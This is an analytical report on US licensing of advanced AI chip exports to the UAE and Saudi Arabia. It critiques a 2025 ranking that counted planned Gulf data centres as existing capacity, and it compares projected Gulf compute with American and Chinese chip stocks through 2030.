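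The word "equivalent" suggests that the department capped computing power rather than the number of chips. If so, Humain could use its approval for AMD chips of similar speed, or for about 10,000 Rubin chips instead of 35,000 Blackwells. The UAE's annual allowance, however, is reportedly set as a number of chips.

Semafor also reported that G42 now had the chips it needed for the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. But 35,000 GB300s would use only about 70 of the first 200 megawatts. Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, may be bringing in the rest of the chips. Another 65,000 would cost between $1.9 billion and $3.4 billion, which fits the "several billion" Bloomberg reported. However, nobody has published where Oracle's chips will go.

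### Changes in 2026

No later licence with a published quantity is known for either country. The July 2026 rule removed the licence requirement for shipments to the main buyers in the UAE. The exemption depends on the recipient and end users, not the seller, so any chip company can ship to G42 without a licence.

Under the Federal Register text, the approval of UAE government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. A company that is not on the list can ask to be added, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

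The list omits Aleria, an Abu Dhabi AI company. It plans to install 28 racks of Rubin chips in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). At 72 chips per rack, that is about 2,000 chips, or 18,000 H100e, nearly as much capacity as Microsoft's September licences cover. MGX still needs licences too. The promise to review its applications favourably appears only in the rule's introduction and authorises nothing by itself, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

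No other Middle Eastern state has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The others still need individual licences, but these can also be large, as with Qatar's 300,000 chips. If those chips are all Blackwells, they equal 750,000 H100e, more than four times the amount approved for G42 and Humain combined.

### What has arrived

Humain received its first Nvidia chips within about six weeks of its approval. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the shipment on LinkedIn shortly before the end of 2025 and said his team would try to have everything running by the new year, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. He did not say how many chips had arrived. Humain was running both Nvidia B300s and AMD MI355Xs by September 2026, according to TelecomTV, so at least part of each order had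 arrived.

Ferreira, in *Qualcomm's 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment*, gave a figure for one Saudi delivery, reporting that Humain had installed 1,024 of Qualcomm's AI100 chips. The fastest AI100 card has less than half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so 1,024 cards add fewer than 500 H100e. However, the article's headline calls them "systems", and a system can hold several cards, so the total could be higher.

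The UAE waited longer for its first batch, which its ambassador announced on 8 May 2026, 170 days after the Commerce Department approved G42's purchase. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) links the batch to that approval, which suggests that the chips were for G42. The ambassador didn't name the recipient or say how many chips had arrived, but he said more were on the way. The UAE Embassy page, which also covers the July rule, still mentions only the first batch.

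Quantities are public for only two sets of deliveries, Microsoft's older chips and Humain's Qualcomm cards. Together they come to roughly 7,000 H100e, nearly all of it from before the deals. The total delivered must be higher, because Humain also has Nvidia and AMD systems serving customers. Under the known approvals, G42 could have received up to 87,500 H100e by July 2026. Its imports since then have no public limit, and neither government has published a count.

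### Approvals beside one year of the allowance

Microsoft's September licences and G42's approval cover about 42,500 chips, or 8.5% of the 500,000 the UAE could reportedly import in a year. If the permits for Oracle, Microsoft and the other American companies were worth $3 billion, the total rises to between 93,000 and 140,000 chips, or 19 to 28%. That range covers the 14 months between the deal and the July 2026 rule, so it slightly overstates the yearly rate.

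G42's chips so far amount to 35% of its reported share of 100,000 a year, a higher percentage than for the total. For the American companies, chips whose quantity is known amount to 2% of their 400,000, or between 14 and 26% under the $3 billion assumption.

Sources told Bloomberg in October that before Trump's trip the US had at one point planned to approve up to about 100,000 chips a year for the UAE, and later raised the limit to 500,000. The lower number was therefore a real proposal, and PC Gamer had not confused it with G42's share. Approvals up to July 2026 came much closer to the original plan than to the final one.

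In Saudi Arabia, Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor, and its export approval covers 9% of them. Amwal reports a larger plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia units in three years, but some of those would go to data centres in the United States.

### Why the licences came slowly

The Commerce Department decided on licences case by case, and decisions could take months and often ran late, according to the Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. Freifeld reported that officials also disagreed about whether G42 should get any chips, partly because it might serve Chinese customers. Semafor reported that the export rules for G42 were still undefined in October 2025, which frustrated Andrew Feldman, the head of the American chip company Cerebras.

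Some officials told Bloomberg that the May 2025 accord had too little detail on how the UAE would protect the chips. The Commerce Department later made the approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish.

More is known about the Emirati safeguards than about those of Saudi Arabia's Humain, which remain undisclosed. Profit reports that the UAE replaced Chinese-made systems, removed Chinese staff and sold related investments. G42 is also testing a system it calls a Common Operating Picture, which uses cryptography to track every job on its chips and lets American partners check in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has described this as voluntary, so it may go beyond what the licence requires. Microsoft and G42 have had a binding agreement since 2024 on cybersecurity, physical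 security and checks on customers' identities.

The requirement for matching Emirati investment in the United States also affected later permits. Bloomberg reported that their timing would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed. Matching G42's 35,000 chips would take $1 billion to $1.8 billion, only about 1% of the $140 billion a year that the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge implies. But in October 2025 the UAE had not divided that pledge into specific projects, so the delay probably had more to do with agreeing on projects than with finding the money.

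### Opening tranche or lasting brake

In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman calls 35,000 chips modest next to the needs of a gigawatt site, but argues that the November 2025 approvals set up the legal mechanism for much larger sales. Talal Al Kaissi, who negotiated with the Commerce Department for G42, told Semafor that the campus was "going to require a lot more". Amit Jain, chief executive of the American video company Luma AI, said the approvals had removed the biggest uncertainty about Saudi Arabia, and he planned to start using computing capacity there within weeks.

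On the opposite reading, every further batch gives Washington another chance to delay or refuse. Early in 2026, after the approvals, the two governments were still discussing measures "needed to unlock advanced AI chip exports to the UAE", according to UAE Preferred. Soliman himself warns that slow approvals reduce the return on chips because newer models soon overtake them. Delays can therefore lower the value of a deal even if the department eventually grants every licence.

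The July rule largely settled the matter for the UAE in favour of the first reading, at least until G42's exemption expires in April 2027. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the rule left no room for debate within the administration. Shortages of power and finished buildings now limit the main buyers more than licensing does. G42 could keep its exemption by becoming a US company, but Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define what that means.

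Congress could still make a renewal difficult. Senator Elizabeth Warren has objected to G42's exemption, citing reported concerns that technology could reach China. She also pointed out that Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, had bought a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

Licences still limit Saudi Arabia. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington offers other Gulf states similar treatment, and the Qatar approval suggests that the department is willing to license large quantities. Humain will need a decision soon because it plans to start installing Rubin chips for an American client in June 2027, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That client's roughly 15,000 chips would equal about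 130,000 H100e, about 50% more than the total Humain is publicly known to have permission to buy.

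## A 2025 ranking that placed the UAE second in the world

In August 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued any Nvidia licences under the deals, a widely quoted ranking put the UAE second in the world for AI computing power and Saudi Arabia third. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the Texas company TRG Datacenters, gave the United States 39.7 million H100e, the UAE 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia 7.2 million, with China seventh at 400,000. TRG had added up a public table by Epoch AI that lists planned AI clusters alongside working ones, and almost none of the Gulf capacity existed.

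Several news outlets accepted the result without questioning it. Combs's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* called it a sign that the Gulf's AI ambitions were beginning to produce results. Middle East Online's *UAE consolidates position as global AI superpower* reported that the UAE "possesses" the 23.1 million H100e. Gulf Today's *UAE secures second place in global 2025 AI rankings* (2025) gave the UAE 23.1 "H100-equivalent megabytes", apparently misreading the M for "million" as megabytes, a unit of storage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, *AI Megaprojects Push UAE and Saudi to Global Frontlines in AI Development*, was more accurate, since the totals did come from megaprojects. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025) was still citing the ranking in September.

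### Rebuilding the Gulf totals

Epoch AI's table has one row per cluster, or per phase of a cluster. Dividing each row's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's gives these figures for the UAE:

| UAE row | Status | Power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gigawatt campus | Planned for 2030 | 5,000 MW | 20.2 million |
| Stargate UAE, full cluster | Planned for 2029 | 1,000 MW | 2.53 million |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Planned for 2026 | 200 MW | 253,000 |
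| Microsoft and G42, probably in Ajman | Planned for 2025 | 100 MW | 55,000 |
| Microsoft and G42, two smaller sites | Planned, no date | 60 MW | 30,000 |
| Core42's Nvidia system | Existing | 2 MW | 1,272 |
| Total | | 6,362 MW | 23.1 million |

Both totals match the ranking's figures for the UAE, 23.1 million H100e and 6.4 gigawatts. The rows with a chip count add up to about 186,000, and TRG Datacenters reports just over 188,000. TRG also counts eight clusters, while the table above has seven. The missing cluster must be small, because the other seven account for nearly all of the reported totals.

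The Saudi total can be rebuilt in the same way:

| Saudi row | Status | Power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataVolt's campus at Neom, complete | Planned for 2031 | 1,500 MW | 5.05 million |
| Humain, full 500 megawatts | Planned for 2030 | 500 MW | 1.52 million |
| DataVolt's campus at Neom, first phase | Planned for 2028 | 300 MW | 505,000 |
| Humain, first 18,000 GB300s | Planned for 2026 | 63 MW | 45,000 |
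| Saudi Data and AI Authority, 5,000 Blackwell chips | Planned, no date | 12 MW | 13,000 |
| King Abdullah University's Shaheen III | Planned, no date | 5 MW | 2,800 |
| Three Aramco systems | Existing | 14 MW | 8,400 |
| Total | | about 2,400 MW | 7.1 million |

TRG Datacenters almost certainly produced its ranking by adding up every row for each country in Epoch AI's data. The ranking lists 7.2 million H100 equivalents for Saudi Arabia, which is the sum of the country's rows using Epoch AI's rounded figures, such as 5.1 million for Neom. The totals for power (2.4 gigawatts) and clusters (nine) also match, and the rows add up to 53,869 chips, compared with the published 54,000.

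### What the sums get wrong

The ranking's largest error is that it counts planned chips as if they were already running. All but one of the UAE rows above have the status "Planned", and those planned rows supply more than 99.99% of the total. TRG Datacenters dropped Epoch AI's clear label and wrote that the country "has" 188,000 chips. Of these, 100,000 were an estimate for buildings on land that workers had only begun clearing that June.

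The sums also count some plans more than once, though this is a secondary mistake. Each of the two largest UAE rows includes the row below it, so the ranking counts Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts three times. A column in Epoch AI's table records which earlier phase each row builds on. Keeping only the largest row in each chain of phases cuts the UAE's total by 2.8 million H100e (12%) and Saudi Arabia's by 0.55 million (8%).

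A third problem is that the biggest rows are guesses about hardware that nobody had ordered. The 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus accounts for 88% of the UAE's total, and its 20 million H100e was a very rough estimate. Epoch AI used different densities for sites due in 2030. The table lists Meta's Louisiana data centre at 2,260 megawatts and 5.1 million H100e, or about 2.2 H100e per kilowatt, compared with 4 for the Abu Dhabi campus. At the Louisiana density, the Abu Dhabi campus would have 11 million H100e, and the UAE's total would fall by almost 40%.

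The projection for Neom is even less certain. The complete campus makes up 71% of the Saudi total, and Epoch AI calls its 2031 date a very rough guess. The table row includes a report of a $5 billion agreement for the full 1.5 gigawatts, but at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 130 megawatts with chips installed. By late 2026 the developers were planning only 100 megawatts for 2028, down from the 300 in the table.

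Epoch AI estimates that the table held only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2025, and a similar share of China's. It included only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China, such as the H20. But coverage of the large American companies was no better, at about 15%, so the gaps alone can't explain why China trails the United States by a factor of 100.

The gaps in the table matter in a comparison with the Gulf, because it included the whole Abu Dhabi campus on the basis of one press release but left out most of the chips already running in China. About 220,000 of the 400,000 H100e listed for China came from existing systems. If that was 10 to 20% of China's real existing capacity, the country had roughly 1 to 2 million H100e running. Epoch AI also removes the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures heavily, so outsiders can't check those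 rows for overlapping phases.

### Half of the American total was a rumour

The United States came first largely because of a campus that Meta might never build. Epoch AI lists it as "Meta $200B Campus Rumor" and marks it "Unlikely". It adds 20.2 million H100e, or 51% of the American total. The other American entries add up to roughly 19 million, so TRG Datacenters must have included the campus to reach 39.7 million.

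Removing that rumoured row without fixing the other problems would leave the United States with 19.5 million H100e and put the UAE first in the world, an even stranger ranking.

South Korea ranks fourth for the same reason. Nearly all of its 5.1 million H100e come from one planned 3-gigawatt site. The site's reported cost is up to $35 billion, about a third of what 3 gigawatts would cost at Epoch AI's rate. France's total is also almost entirely planned, and more than half of it comes from a single campus.

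The ranking can be defended only in part as a list of plans. Without the Meta rumour and the repeated phases, the United States would have about 17 to 18 million H100e and the UAE 20.3 million, which would put the UAE first. But if Meta's Louisiana site had the density assumed for Abu Dhabi, the American total would rise by 4 million and the United States would lead again. The UAE had one of the largest announced projects in the world in mid-2025, but which country ranked first depended on guesses about chips that did not yet exist.

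### Counting only the existing sites

The next table covers the same ten countries as the ranking but counts only rows marked as existing. It leaves out phases that a later existing phase replaced and entries that look like duplicates. The American and Chinese figures are approximate.

| Country, in the ranking's order | Published total (H100e) | Existing sites only (H100e) | Share existing |
|---|---|---|---|
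| United States | 39.7 million | about 900,000 | 2% |
| UAE | 23.1 million | 1,272 | under 0.01% |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 8,400 | 0.1% |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 3,300 | under 0.1% |
| France | 2.4 million | 13,000 | 0.5% |
| India | 1.2 million | 4,100 | 0.3% |
| China | 400,000 | about 220,000 | 55% |
| United Kingdom | 120,000 | 7,500 | 6% |
| Finland | 72,000 | 12,000 | 16% |
| Germany | 51,000 | 25,000 | 49% |

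China rises from seventh to second, and the UAE falls from second place to last. Among all the countries in the table, the UAE would rank roughly twentieth.

Saudi Arabia does better than the UAE mainly because of 19,725 Groq chips in Dammam, which have been running since January 2025. They supply 7,500 of the kingdom's 8,400 H100e, but Epoch AI notes that the cluster can serve models but not train them. The chips are probably the core of the inference hub that Humain and Groq later advertised. The other two Aramco systems are an oil-industry supercomputer from 2021 and a set of 416 H100s.

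The figure for the UAE is certainly too low, because it leaves out about 6,800 H100e of chips that Microsoft had brought in under licences from the Biden administration. Adding them gives roughly 8,000 H100e, close to the Saudi figure. Other systems may also have been unlisted, but with Microsoft's chips included, the published total would still be nearly 3,000 times too high.

Epoch AI's own reading of the data was nothing like the ranking. In May 2025 it put the United States at about three-quarters of the world's cluster capacity and China at 15%. A more detailed breakdown on the same page has these shares:

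| Country or group | Share of capacity |
|---|---|
| United States | 74.5% |
| China | 14.1% |
| European Union | 4.8% |
| Norway | 1.8% |
| Japan | 1.4% |
| All others, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia | 3.5% |

These shares cover 417 clusters with a known country, 16-bit speed and first date of operation. Requiring that date excludes planned campuses, which have never operated. Norway and Japan, fourth and fifth here, are outside the ranking's top ten because neither had a giant planned project.

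The UAE's own share can be estimated from Norway's. The Norwegian clusters in the table contain 20,480 H100s and the UAE's one existing cluster listed above contains 1,272:

*1.8% × 1,272 ÷ 20,480 = 0.11%*

Epoch AI warns that any country's true share could easily differ from its estimate by 5 percentage points or more because its coverage is so thin. That margin is wide for a small country and is a reason to distrust the exact order below China, but it doesn't make it credible that the UAE has 58 times as much capacity as China.

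### Checks for any national ranking

The ranking must include future capacity. Its ten countries add up to 79 million H100e, but chip companies had sold roughly 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. The UAE's figure alone was larger than that worldwide total.

If a ranking also gives the number of chips, dividing one figure by the other shows whether they describe the same machines:

*23.1 million H100e ÷ 188,000 chips = 123 H100e per chip*

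Even a Rubin chip is worth only 8.8 H100e, so the UAE result is impossible. The error arises because the two largest UAE rows have an estimate of computing capacity but no chip count, so they add to the capacity total but not to the chip total. Saudi Arabia's figures give 133 H100e per chip. China's give 0.6, which is plausible for a mixture of older and export-limited chips, though a plausible ratio doesn't prove that the data are complete. India's give 2.4, about right for Blackwell, but most of its chips, too, were only planned.

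Power capacity is a useful check on the ranking where chip counts are missing. The ranking listed 6.4 gigawatts for AI alone in the UAE, 13 times the 496 megawatts that the energy ministry reported for all the country's data centres in 2025. It listed 2.4 gigawatts for Saudi Arabia, five times the capacity of all that country's data centres in early 2026.

If the source table is public, a reader can usually check a ranking like this by looking at the table's five or six largest rows. Their status and completion dates show whether the sites exist, and their names often show that several rows are phases of one project. The largest row's share of a country's total shows how much the country's rank depends on a single project. That share was more than 90% for both India and South Korea, so cancelling one project would have removed either country from the top of the list.

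A low figure needs a different check, whether the people compiling the data could have seen the country's machines, and for China they mostly could not. Scaling up a small sample gives a better estimate than treating it as the total, provided the comparison countries' samples are scaled up in the same way.

In such tables, "a country's computing power" normally means the machines located there, whoever owns or uses them. Epoch AI's table, for example, credits the United States with Condor Galaxy 3, a supercomputer that G42 and the American company Cerebras planned for Dallas. Epoch AI also points out that developers abroad can rent many of the clusters through cloud services.

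## The Gulf figures beside US and Chinese stocks

One year of the UAE's reported allowance, filled with Blackwell chips, would equal 1.25 million H100e, about 6% of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and slightly more than the known legal stock of all Chinese companies. This overstates the Gulf's relative capacity, because few of those chips are known to have arrived and the world total has probably more than doubled since then. If deliveries run two years late or reach half the planned volume, the UAE and Saudi Arabia together would hold about 0.6–2.4% of world capacity in 2030.

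### How Epoch AI estimates the world stock

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales. For Nvidia, it starts with the company's reported revenue from computing products and estimates how many chips of each type that revenue bought:

*H100e sold = revenue from a chip ÷ average price × H100e per chip*

For the third quarter of 2024, for example, Epoch AI lists about 791,000 H100s and H200s (90% range 676,000 to 930,000) at $25,000 each, or $19.8 billion in total. It also lists 274,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. These add only 41,000 H100e because each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100.

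The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable, because the company has sometimes disclosed how many chips it has shipped. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's chips, and it has no revenue model for Huawei's. The totals leave out smaller chip makers and most chips sold before 2022, and they don't subtract chips that owners have retired.

Chip companies sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia accounted for 2.96 million, Google for 976,000, AMD for 226,000, Amazon for 221,000 and Huawei for 132,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If new chips take a quarter to install, about 15.5 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then.

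Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the first half of 2026 added almost 13 million H100e, bringing the total to about 33 million by the end of June. The cumulative total was about 12 million in mid-2025 and grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives a similar figure of 31 million.

If sales keep growing at the same rate, the total will be about 53 million by the end of 2026. It could be lower, because Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recognised no revenue from its new Rubin chips by July. But Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google chips, measured in H100e, doubled between the second and third quarters.

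### American owners

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world stock at the end of 2025 (about 14.2 million H100e), up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held around 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of it from its own TPU chips.

These figures count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, not the customer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented. That is more computing capacity than a full year's UAE allowance of Blackwell chips would provide.

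### China's stock, with and without smuggled chips

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world stock at the end of 2025. The newsletter *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* quotes a New York Times figure of 1.16 million H100e, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024. China's stock grew almost fivefold in two years, but its share fell because the rest of the world bought chips faster.

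This count covers legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, and Huawei's own chips. It excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including them raises China's stock to about 1.8 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimated the total capacity of chips smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. One estimate started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up most of that. Epoch AI reduced the figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100e.

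The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. It gives about 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range, because a seller might handle from a few hundred to 12,000 chips a year.

The answer depends mainly on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, but considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible. If the number of smuggled chips is near the bottom of the estimated range, most of the smuggling is already public. If it is at the top, smugglers have brought in more computing capacity than China obtained legally or made itself.

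ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a larger total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of the difference comes from computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Part of China's computing capacity | Epoch AI (H100e) | ChinaTalk (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 1.16 million |
| Other Chinese chip makers | Not counted | 200,000 |
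| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 450,000 |
| Total inside China | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Rented abroad | Not counted | 1.0 million |
| Total | 1.8 million | 2.8 million |

The matching totals inside China are weaker confirmation than they seem, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, and its lower estimate of smuggling happens to offset the chips it added from other Chinese makers. Its separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, is better evidence and also came to about 2.8 million. But ChinaTalk does not expect either figure to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

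Official Chinese figures measure computing capacity by 16-bit speed. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports 788 exaflops for June 2025, where an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so this equals about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100s, which is close to Epoch AI's figure excluding smuggled chips.

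A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the same date. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals 1.6 million H100s, which is closer to the estimates that include smuggling.

### Location, owner and power

Counting chips by location gives China a larger share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Those shares come from customs records and domestic production data. The remaining 18% or so is in all other countries, including the Gulf states.

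Part of the gap between 5% by owner and 10% by location is probably smuggling, because customs records can include chips that sellers never reported as sales to China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

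The 72% for the United States and the 71% for the five hyperscalers are close only by coincidence, because the hyperscalers own many chips abroad and other companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, own many in the United States. Oracle runs a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, for TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. The cluster counts as Malaysian by location and American by owner. Similarly, chips that Microsoft or Oracle installs in Abu Dhabi count toward the UAE's share by location and the American share by owner. All the Gulf shares below are by location.

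The older figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which put about 75% of AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China, came from lists of known clusters, not trade data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such lists as lower bounds.

China also looks larger when its share is measured in electrical power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's place in AI, gives China 11.5% of world AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power but only 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE would have three times that computing capacity with 200 megawatts.

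### The Gulf beside these stocks

| Quantity | H100e | Share of the 20 million sold by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Google alone | about 5 million | 25% |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.74 million | 9% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Chinese companies, with smuggled chips | 1.8 million (1.4–2.8 million) | 9% |
| Chinese companies, with capacity rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |
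| **UAE allowance, one year of Blackwell chips** | 1.25 million | 6% |
| **First 200 MW of Stargate UAE** | 250,000 | 1.3% |
| **November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain** | 175,000 | 0.9% |
| **Humain's planned installations in 2026** | 50,000–65,000 | 0.3% |

The rows in bold are permissions or plans, while the others are estimates of chips that companies already had. At the sales rate of late 2025, the world's chip companies needed 25 days to sell as much capacity as a year's allowance of Blackwell chips, and at the rate projected for late 2026 they would need 10. The two November approvals equal less than two days of sales at the projected rate.

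The yearly allowance is 2.4% of the 53 million H100e expected by the end of 2026, down from 6%, and the two approvals fall to 0.3%. These shares exclude any chips imported without a licence since July.

The Gulf's share would be higher if measured by capacity to serve AI agents. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak computing capacity but about 73% of its capacity for serving agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. An all-Blackwell fleet's share of serving capacity is therefore about 1.5 times its share of H100e, and a year's allowance would be nearly 6% of the mid-2026 total instead of 4%. The serving-capacity figures are based on modelled speeds, and in one test the GB300 reached only about half its predicted speed.

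### The Gulf's share in 2028 and 2030

In this example, the UAE imports its full allowance of 500,000 chips every year from 2026, Blackwells in the first year and Rubins after that. Humain installs Rubin chips at a steady pace from 2027 to 2030 to meet its target of 3 gigawatts. On this schedule, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would together have about 14 million H100e at the end of 2028 and 27 million at the end of 2030.

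For the world, annual sales start at 33 million H100e in 2026 and keep growing 2.5-fold a year:

*World stock at the end of 2028 = 20 + 33 + 83 + 207 = 343 million H100e*

Extrapolating to the end of 2030 gives 2.15 billion. That is hard to believe, because it would take about 800 gigawatts of IT power even with Rubin chips. Europe 2031 forecasts only about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide by 2031, since shortages of chip-making equipment will probably slow the stock's growth from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold.

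The table therefore includes a slower path, which starts from the same 53 million H100e at the end of 2026. On this path, the stock grows 2.2-fold in 2027, and the annual growth factor then falls by equal amounts each year to 1.25 in 2031. The world would have 229 million H100e at the end of 2028 and 588 million at the end of 2030.

| Gulf deliveries | Gulf stock, 2028 | Share if sales keep growing 2.5× a year | Share if growth slows | Gulf stock, 2030 | Share if sales keep growing 2.5× a year | Share if growth slows |
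|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 14 million | 4.1% | 6.1% | 27 million | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Two years late | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 0.6% | 14 million | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Half volume | 7 million | 2.0% | 3.1% | 13 million | 0.6% | 2.3% |

A delay removes more than 90% of the Gulf's share in 2028 but only about half in 2030. Newer chips would partly offset the delay. If the UAE's late deliveries were all Rubin chips, the Gulf would have about 4.5 million H100e in 2028, or 1.3 to 1.9% of the world stock.

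Even if every delivery arrives on time, the Gulf's share peaks at 6 to 7% around the end of 2027 and then falls, because the UAE's allowance is fixed. To hold its share, the UAE would need a larger allowance or chips much faster than those other buyers get.

Limited power makes half of the planned deliveries more realistic than all of them. Full delivery on schedule would require more than 10 gigawatts of IT power in the two countries by 2030, but SemiAnalysis forecast somewhat over 6 gigawatts for the whole Middle East. Half of the deliveries would require just over 5 gigawatts.

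The record of other announced projects also suggests caution about plans of this size. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks about 2 million Nvidia GB200s and GB300s in named projects. At the start of July 2026, just under 5% of them were deployed and about 80% were only announced. Humain's plan for up to 600,000 was the largest in the index. The deployed share understates deployment across the industry, because Nvidia had shipped about three million Blackwell chips by late 2025, mostly to fleets that the index doesn't cover. It is a better guide to publicly announced projects like Humain's.

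### Published forecasts

Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, estimates that the six Gulf monarchies could take 5 to 10% of the world's new AI GPUs over the next decade, which is a share of annual sales, not of the stock. In the on-time case, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would add about 6.4 million H100e a year from 2027. That would be 8 to 10% of world sales in 2027, within Soliman's range, and 0.5 to 3.3% in 2030, below it.

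To keep even a 5% share in 2030, the Gulf would need about 1.1 million Rubin chips that year if world growth slows, compared with roughly 730,000 in the on-time case. It would need somewhat fewer if "GPUs" excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia and AMD supplied about 70% of the capacity sold in late 2025, so the Gulf's share of GPUs alone would be about 1.4 times as high. Qatar's 300,000 chips would also raise the Gulf's share. But the forecast still requires the Gulf states to receive far more chips each year than they have so far, and to keep increasing their purchases.

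Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have about 11% of world AI capacity by the end of the decade. It lists 5 gigawatts of large announced projects in the UAE and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. If all 8.5 gigawatts were running, they would be 2.3% of the forecast world total of 370 gigawatts, and about a fifth of the capacity forecast for those countries.

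That calculation uses power, so Rubin's high 8-bit speed doesn't inflate the result. The result still agrees with the half-volume and late cases under slower growth. A Gulf share above 5% in 2030 would require both full deliveries and a sharper slowdown elsewhere than Europe 2031 projects.

### The Abu Dhabi campus beside the largest US sites

The largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, already has more IT power than Stargate UAE is supposed to have when complete. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk formed by merging his AI company into SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1,246 megawatts and 1.48 million H100e running in late November 2026, nearly six times the capacity planned for Stargate UAE's first two buildings.

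| Site | IT power | H100e | Status or projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | Running |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site, used by Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Running |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1.02 million | Running |
| **Stargate UAE, first two buildings** | 200 MW | 253,000 | December 2026 |
| **Stargate UAE, complete** | 1,000 MW | 2.02 million | Early 2028 |
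| Microsoft's Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | No estimate used here | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Stargate, Shackelford County, Texas | about 1,400 MW | 4.2 million | Fourth quarter of 2028 |
| **Whole Abu Dhabi campus** | 5,000 MW | about 10 million | 2030 or later |

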